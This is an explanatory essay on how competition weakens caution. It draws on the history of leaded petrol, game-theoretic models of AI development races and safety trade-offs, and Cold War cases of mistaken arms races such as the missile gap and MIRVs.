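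West Germany cut the permitted lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976, apparently at little cost to its economy. Britain received similar scientific advice in 1971 but postponed its own target of 0.4 grams, and did not decide on 0.15 until 1981. It had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, which may have made ministers less eager to cut lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

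The best evidence of the harm comes from the period when lead was being removed. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans and household paint, so petrol does not account for the whole fall. A combined analysis of seven groups of children found that children with 10 micrograms per decilitre scored about six IQ points lower than those with less than 1. One estimate put the economic benefit of the fall at $100 billion to $300 billion for the American children born in each year.

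According to an estimate in *The Nation* (2000), about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Many of them would never have been diagnosed. The magazine also cites an estimate that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. Deaths are harder to attribute to lead than lost IQ points, because heart disease has many other causes. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the research, says that scientists now know of no safe level of lead.

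### What can be said for the companies and the committee

The additive had real benefits. GM's engineers expected it to make possible engines at least 50 per cent more efficient, at a time when many Americans feared that oil would run out. A naval officer told the 1925 conference that it was the only satisfactory aviation fuel the Navy had. The committee also lacked good tools for detecting lead poisoning. No blood test for lead existed, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. Kehoe himself had told the conference that doctors considered "stippled" blood cells very good evidence of chronic lead poisoning, but they did not know whether a stippled worker who felt well would later become ill. *Tetraethyllead* overstates this gap when it says that scientists did not recognise the stippling found in many garage workers as a warning sign.

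Uncertainty is a reasonable defence of the decision to let sales resume in 1926, with conditions. It does not excuse the government for neglecting the follow-up research, which the committee had requested because of that uncertainty. Incomplete evidence was a reason to allow debate, so uncertainty does not explain why a company needed to approve a government laboratory's drafts, or why the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor in 1936 to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous.

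The defence also fails to explain what the companies said about alternatives. In April 1925 Midgley and Charles Kettering, his superior at GM, said that no other available material known to science could do the job. Yet drivers in about two dozen other industrial countries were using alternatives, mostly alcohol blends. Midgley and Kettering may have meant that nothing else was as cheap, which was probably true, but the public could have weighed a claim about price against the risk. Environmental History's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* explains that outsiders had difficulty checking such claims until Midgley's files became public in 1991.

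Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, privately accepted the risk of leaded petrol, partly for fear of foreign competition. He agreed in a letter that lead was undesirable in the human body, but thought that restrictions on that basis would make progress impossible, and wrote of the need "to survive among the nations". Yet he also wrote an unsigned editorial in a medical journal vouching for the additive's "complete safety" while Ethyl was secretly paying him as a consultant. This kept readers from weighing the risk for themselves.

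The evidence of deception is stronger for the tobacco industry, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. They included a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo with the line "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge relied on these documents in ruling that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. The published papers on leaded petrol establish that the companies knew of alternatives and had influence over research, but they do not show that Kehoe disbelieved his own conclusions, and he may well have been sincere. A company that wants favourable research can fund a scientist who already agrees with it, so the delegates of 1925 had good reason to insist on public money even if everyone involved was honest.

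## How competition lowers caution: the race models

Competition can lead people to ignore a warning even when everyone believes it, because each side fears that the other will finish first. Political scientists and economists have built models of this situation, which help to work out when competition would make people careless and what might stop it. The models can't prove that a particular company or government acted out of this fear.

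### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) argued that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, a problem he called the *security dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states have few such harmless measures. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it, with some reason, as a weapon against them, but they often overlooked how vulnerable German trade was to the British fleet.

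Fear can make people forget that restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, but not the case where neither did. It concluded that Britain should build.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The tables rate each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's rating first. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the ratings are:

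| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

A *trust dilemma* differs in one respect, which is that mutual restraint is now the best outcome for both:

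| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a rabbit had better do the same, or he will go hungry.

Reassurance is useless in the prisoner's dilemma, because even if A is certain that B will hold back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. A and B need enforcement, such as a penalty of more than one point for racing. In the trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Restraint is better if *q* is above one half. Inspections that let each side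 see what the other is doing can raise *q* above that.

The worse a betrayal would be, the more trust they need. If A's payoff for holding back alone were −5 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that B would hold back too. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited in this way drove the security dilemma more than anything else. He recommended inspection, and also splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side loses little if the other cheats.

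Many disagreements about AI depend on which payoff table applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper rejects that view, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Other scholars regard the competition as a trust dilemma.

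### Racing to the precipice

The tables allow only two choices, but a laboratory can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let several teams choose how careful to be while they compete to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
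- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The last quantity, *e*, is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

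Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team. Overtaking therefore pays only if

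*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety to at most Δ/*e* without tempting the second team to overtake. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The second team is then indifferent between overtaking (worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2) and staying behind (worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale and are not forecasts.

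At enmity 0.5, both teams would gain from a promise to be completely safe. The leader would still win, and the value of the outcome would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the second team. The leader would have no reason to break the promise, but the second team could cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win, which is worth about 0.8 to it. Someone therefore has to make sure that the second team keeps its word. At enmity 1, the second team gains nothing from the promise.

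### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens with more teams, and when teams know less about each other. They assume that capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
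|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add to the danger in all three rows. A team that knows nobody's capability has a one in two chance of winning against one rival, but only a one in five chance against four. With less chance of winning, it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

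Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means every other team is weak too. When they know everyone's capability, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. Public information can still be safer than private information if both enmity and μ are low.

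Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the conclusion about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added luck, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. In their main example, public information becomes safer than private information once luck matters enough that a team ahead by 0.1 wins no more than about 65 per cent of the time. A leader who might lose anyway gains little from cutting safety slightly, and the runner-up can then be more careful too. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but a government probably could not keep a laboratory ignorant of what it can do.

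They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losing side also tests dangerous technology, it adds to the risk directly. Each side then gains less safety from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them.

A larger lead doesn't always reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a country that is behind won't use a risky technology before catching up if it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. But if hostility is high, a wider gap can increase the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a wider gap always lets the leader be more careful.

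The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that having more laboratories strengthens the incentive to race under its main assumptions, but not under all the assumptions it considers. An official who normally welcomes competition would have to weigh its benefits to customers against this risk.

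### People in an experimental race

All these models assume that the competitors calculate correctly. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that successful strategies spread, as they do in evolution. In its model, developers take many steps towards a powerful AI, and those who ignore safety save money and move faster but risk a setback. If powerful AI is close, those who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves society worse off.

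Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people. Paired participants each chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a one in five chance of ending each round.

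Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would do so next rose by roughly 80 to 90 per cent. This analysis covered 338 people, but the researchers planned it only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the result needs replication.

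The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development if both sides had just played safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Being ahead had no such effect on players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The experiment also left out the shared disaster central to the other models, since careless players risked only their own winnings.

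### Rivals who can respond to each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, but real laboratories can watch their rivals for years and change course. Jervis noted that a prisoner's dilemma repeated without a known end starts to resemble the stag hunt, because someone who cheats now may lose the other side's cooperation later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate β.

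In the simplest version, the risk is constant while AI is ahead of safety research. Let α be 2, β be 1 and *g* be 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both keep pace with safety research, by (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5. What happens depends on how the yearly risk compares with that gain:

- If the risk is below 0.5, both firms make more money by racing, even allowing for the disaster, and they can't keep up a slower pace together.
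- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both prefer a slower pace, but a firm whose rival races regardless should race too. Either pattern can last.
- If it is above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

The upper limit is (1 − *g*)α because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth without the benefit of its rival slowing down too. The middle range is a trust dilemma, which the firms might escape without a government. In the lowest range the firms have no dilemma because they are getting what they want, and only the public would be better off if they slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and say that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to others.

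Information helps here because each firm can make its restraint depend on the other's. A firm that can keep its best AI secret for a time can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, restraint survives only if this period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models. *Racing to the Precipice* warned that openness could be dangerous, but the teams in its model could use what they learned only to compete. Openness seems most useful when firms have some agreement and can use the information to check that it is being kept.

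Monitoring must also be fast and reliable. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models a race in which a firm that stops, stops for good. If firms learn of a rival's decision too slowly, both may go on racing until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to respond in time if it stops. Too much doubt about whether the rival is rational has a similar effect. A firm can also lose by racing a rival that isn't racing, as has happened in history.

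A firm may be able to slow its rivals by committing to caution first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down if this commitment is convincing. A promise the firm can quietly abandon would not have this effect.

### One winner, and safety that costs speed

The race is less dangerous if coming second is tolerable. A company that expects to sell a good product a few months after its rival has low enmity, in the model's terms, and can be more careful. It might even release its product too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can make firms release AI too early to be first, but can also make them wait while rivals take the risk of trying it out. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much a firm gains by being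 first.

The assumption that safety slows development matters just as much. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, by the same reasoning the leader would choose twice as much safety, 0.8 instead of 0.4 in the example with enmity of 0.5. Some precautions probably slow development very little, since customers also want an AI that follows instructions. Others, such as months of tests on a finished product, clearly delay its release. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards methods in which carelessness brings little advantage.

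The race models also assume, less obviously, that a disaster hurts the firm that causes it. Ethyl's patent protected it from imitators, and this safe lead gave it the chance to be careful. But it had little reason to be, because leaded petrol mostly harmed other people's health.

### A race to bring in Trojan horses

The researcher Katja Grace objects that people can race when it isn't in their interest. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make it a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize is using the wrong strategy. Similarly, the fact that companies are building AI as fast as they can does not prove that speed serves even their selfish interests.

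Grace's main image is of several cities, each hurrying to drag a large wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that hears its neighbours are pulling in horses learns nothing about what is inside its own. Grace thinks this matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on agreements, on the grounds that rivals will never stop. Both arguments assume that racing is in the rivals' interest, which their behaviour alone can't establish.

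*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a serious reply, arguing that a catastrophe that would strike everyone cancels out of each side's decision because it is equally bad whoever causes it. In the Trojan horse analogy, soldiers who get into any one city go on to sack them all, so a city might reasonably want its own horse in case the horse contains treasure.

The reply works only if racing leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Suppose a country values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at −10. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whoever builds the AI, winning is worth 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and letting the rival win is worth 0.45 − 1, or −0.55. The country should race, and the catastrophe cancels out because its risk is the same either way. But if the rival would be careful when left alone, and a race would double the chance of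 catastrophe to 20 per cent, even certain victory is worth only 0.8 − 2, or −1.2. The country does better to let the rival win, which is still worth −0.55, and better still if nobody builds the AI, which is worth 0. If the country valued a catastrophe at −3 instead, racing would again be the selfish choice, worth 0.2 against 0.15 for letting the rival win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a case where firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With enough competitors, somebody will probably build it anyway, and a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster, with no chance at the prize. Grace's cities would be right to pull in their horses in that case, but they would also have a strong reason to agree that none of them will.

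*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines these possibilities in a model of two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the whole benefit of winning safely. Both countries race if they fear catastrophe relatively little, especially when they are almost level, and both pause out of self-interest if they fear it enough. At levels of fear in between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it.

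The research organisation RAND built its own model of the competition for AGI and concluded that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. The disagreement is mostly about which numbers to put into such models. Nobody has measured how much a race would add to the danger. Governments act on their own estimates, which a warning can change.

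## Races against a rival who was not running

The race models mostly assume that somebody else is racing. A real government has to work out what its rival is doing from spies, photographs and boasts, and it can get this wrong. A *mistaken race* is a rush to beat a rival who is not making the same effort.

In a trust dilemma, a government races only because it fears that the other side will, so it should stop once it learns that the other side isn't racing. If it keeps racing, either that fear was never its main reason or it has since found other reasons. We can check this for four American decisions about nuclear weapons, because historians now know fairly well what the rival was doing and when Washington found out.

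### The German bomb

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. By 1939 scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. That August he and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter.

Belfield (2022) emphasises in *Are you really in a race?* that the Americans needed a lot of persuading. Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after a visiting scientist had lobbied his American colleagues and promised that Britain would share its research. The programme became known as the Manhattan Project and cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

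In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany and had assumed that German physicists knew what American physicists knew. They did know much the same, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build. The same month, the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort, which would have taken three or four years and used materials and workers that the army needed. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, and kept only a small research programme on reactors.

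By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, which suggested that he was not running a secret weapons project. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not rely on that judgment until someone had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material.

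Groves had a point, since the British had failed to see a bomb project, and spies miss things. But, as with the short study of leaded petrol, finding nothing is stronger evidence if the search was likely to succeed. If a German project was as likely as not beforehand, and the British had an 80 per cent chance of noticing one if there was one, their failure to see it lowers the chance that it existed to about 17 per cent. An equally good, independent search that also found nothing would lower it to about 4 per cent.

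Whether 17 per cent is enough to justify a race depends on how bad each mistake would be. If letting Hitler get the bomb first was ten times as bad as building one needlessly, racing made sense at any probability above about 9 per cent. On these invented numbers, Groves was right to press on in January 1944, but by the same reasoning he should have stopped if another good search had found nothing. He wanted every doubt removed, and probably only occupying Germany could have done that.

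In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he told them that it *had been* in one. An Allied team followed the troops into Europe, where it read documents, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November it concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring.

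### Why only one scientist left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, asked to leave as soon as he heard that there was no German bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat says he had already been shocked in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He also explains why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would discuss how to use the bomb only after testing it. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide what happened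 to their work.

The laboratory's security chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and they agreed on a story about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. According to a note in The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. But secrecy can't be the main reason the others stayed. Wellerstein thinks the scientists at Los Alamos had realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target.

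The discovery changed very little. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested a bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Ending the war with Japan was a weighty reason to finish the bomb, but not the one that had persuaded Szilárd. As early as 1943 Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had told him that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. In July 1945 seventy scientists signed a petition by Szilárd asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. Belfield says that the secretary of state, James Byrnes, kept the petition from President Truman.

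### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, from a panel President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed, warned him of a "missile gap". With enough missiles, the Soviet Union might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back.

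The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union really had.

| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs in 1960 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 |
| *Actually deployed by the end of 1960* | *2* |

The United States had an ICBM ready for use in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer ICBMs than its rival.

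Until January 1960 American forecasts gave the number of missiles that the Soviet Union *could* build, and part of the error came from comparing it with the number that the United States *planned* to build. High estimates also helped the Air Force, which wanted missiles and bombers of its own, and the Democrats, who wanted to win the 1960 election. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed about Soviet power. A country that wants to frighten its rival may pretend to race, and pretending cost Khrushchev much less than building the missiles would have.

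Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked secret papers on the Vietnam War, went to work at RAND in the summer of 1958. People there were so sure of a coming Soviet attack that he and another young analyst didn't join the generous pension scheme, because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, which Belfield quotes at length, Ellsberg recalls that a secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. According to a later estimate, which the State Department has published, the Soviets likewise deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers at one complex.

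Ellsberg also saw the small number of Soviet missiles as evidence of Soviet aims. Khrushchev could have built many more in the three years after his first test, the only period when they might have disarmed the United States, but he had chosen not to. RAND's analysts had assumed that he was planning for world conquest, much as Compton had assumed that the Germans would reach the same conclusions as the Americans.

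American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, quickly accepted that it did not exist, according to *The American Prospect* (1994). But the American missile programme went ahead. Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure & Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016) records that by the mid-1960s the United States had settled on 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964. By then the Soviets were building up their forces, and it is hard to tell how many of those launchers they would have wanted if the United States had not built its own.

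Announcing the truth was risky too. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was well ahead. Ellsberg had influenced the speech, but he later thought it had humiliated Khrushchev just after a Soviet concession over Berlin, and might have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had "distracted ourselves and helped distract others" from the real danger, which was both superpowers' buildup of nuclear weapons. Competition can itself be a form of distraction. The country's best analysts spent years focused on a surprise attack that the Soviets were not preparing, which left less time to examine the risks of their own side's plans.

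### Belfield's warning and its limits

Belfield argues from these two cases that the main effect of a mistaken race is to make a dangerous technology arrive sooner. He thinks it plausible that the bomb arrived up to a decade early and large numbers of ICBMs about five years early. If nobody had built a bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953, plans for international control might have fared better. The missile estimate is easier to believe, since the Soviet build-up came about five years later. The bomb estimate is closer to a guess, because it depends on what the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would each have done after a war without a bomb.

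He draws three lessons for people who work on AI, who may one day hear that a rival, most likely China, is about to reach AGI first. They should make sure that there is a race before joining it, and be wary when the evidence for one is secret. They should also remember that governments can't run a crash programme without scientists, who can refuse to advocate it and can leave if its purpose disappears.

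Some readers of the essay replied that it judges the scientists with hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been a catastrophe. Belfield accepts this and says that the scientists were arguably right to start, and that decisions made from 1957 to 1959 were defensible too. He thinks the failure was that the correct information came late and people did little with it. This criticism fits the missile gap better than the Manhattan Project, because in late 1944 the United States still had a war with Japan to justify the project, while in 1961 it had a lead of about ten to one and no comparable emergency.

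Another reader objected that Belfield picked two cases because they were mistakes. Cases chosen that way can't be used to estimate how often governments imagine races, just as the European Environment Agency's histories can't be used to estimate how often governments ignore warnings. Belfield replied that he meant only to add a possibility for people to consider. He mentions another overestimate, the "bomber gap". In the mid-1950s American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had about 30 of the bombers in question in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

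He also mentions a case in which a rival was underestimated. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project. There is reason to suspect that overestimates are more common, since armed forces get larger budgets by reporting large threats, but nobody seems to have counted how often each error occurs.

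Checking was also harder than it looks now, because governments did not yet have satellites. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), the CIA's history of the subject, calls the Soviet missile programme the agency's "most critical and elusive intelligence problem" in twenty years of such research. Belfield thinks that American secrecy then prolonged the mistake, because officials classified the corrected estimate of 1961 above "Top Secret". Secrecy can't have prolonged it for long, since newspapers were reporting doubts about the gap in February 1961 and Gilpatric gave his speech that October. The United States kept building missiles even after the correction was public.

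### Warheads to beat a defence

In the 1960s American engineers worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles", or MIRVs, increased the number of nuclear warheads faster than any other Cold War invention.

One argument for putting several warheads on each missile was that the Soviet Union was building missile defences, and a defence that could stop one warhead might not stop ten. American satellites had found a new system being built near Tallinn in Estonia. Manteuffel explains in *An enigma behind the curtain* that photographs could not easily show how fast its rockets accelerated or how well its radar tracked a target. In the CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* (1965), the heads of defence, army and air force intelligence recorded their view that similar sites in the north-west of the Soviet Union were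 more likely meant for defence against missiles than against aircraft. In fact, the Tallinn system was built to shoot down aircraft, and the only real missile defence was around Moscow.

Manteuffel holds that the misreading led the United States to build weapons it did not need. The misreading probably contributed, and the Pentagon's head of research, John Foster, was still citing the Tallinn system to Congress in 1969. But the idea of MIRVs was older. The Stimson Center quotes a history of the programme that traces it to 1962 and 1963, when planners wanted a cheap way to cover more targets. It also quotes the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who told senators in 1969 that MIRVs were a response to scattered targets, not to missile defences. In a chapter of Krepon and colleagues' book, Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that presidents wanted to be able to hit protected Soviet missiles, partly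 to reassure allies and to look strong.

Later events mostly support these other explanations. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that severely limited missile defences, which largely removed the stated reason for MIRVs. In March 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told a Senate committee that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defence, and that research on them was a precaution in case Moscow broke the treaty. But the United States had been deploying MIRVs since 1970 and continued to do so after his testimony.

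The government had plenty of warning. In the summer of 1969 Edward Brooke and more than forty other senators proposed that both countries stop testing MIRVs, according to a speech in the Congressional Record. In April 1970 the Senate took up a resolution, backed by leaders of both parties, for a mutual freeze on new strategic weapons (record of the debate, 1970). Timing mattered because neither side could fully trust a new warhead without flight tests, which the other could observe. The United States was ready to deploy MIRVs, and the Soviet Union had not begun to test them. Opponents of a freeze replied that a Soviet missile with three unguided warheads might already be close enough to a MIRV.

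The arms talks concentrated on missile defence and did not limit MIRVs. The Arms Control Wonk article *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) describes how the White House offered a ban with conditions it expected Moscow to reject, such as inspections of air-defence sites. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled that Henry Kissinger, then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, teased him for trying to ban something that only the Americans had. The Soviet offer was no more serious. It banned production, which nobody could verify, but allowed the tests the Soviets still needed.

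The American lead did not last. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* concludes that Nixon and Kissinger had gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would follow. Soviet missiles were also larger, so each could eventually carry more warheads. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Yet in July 1970 he had sent Nixon a memo on the danger to American missiles once the Soviets had MIRVs too. The Senate had also warned him, as the Los Angeles Times piece *Kissinger the Revisionist* later pointed out. So the race rested at most partly on a mistake. The administration misjudged the Soviet defences, but it chose MIRVs mainly because it was ahead and wanted to stay ahead.

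### The hydrogen bomb: a rival who was running

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion in a heavy form of hydrogen. More of this fuel makes a bigger explosion, limited only by what a plane or ship can carry.

The government asked a committee of nine scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer for advice on the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight members who attended the meeting opposed an all-out effort to build it. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted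 to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, since a country would have to test the weapon and others could probably detect the test.

The committee considered the possibility of a race. If the Soviet Union was working on a Super, the majority wrote, "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". They also argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs, which the committee wanted to improve, about as effectively as with a Super.

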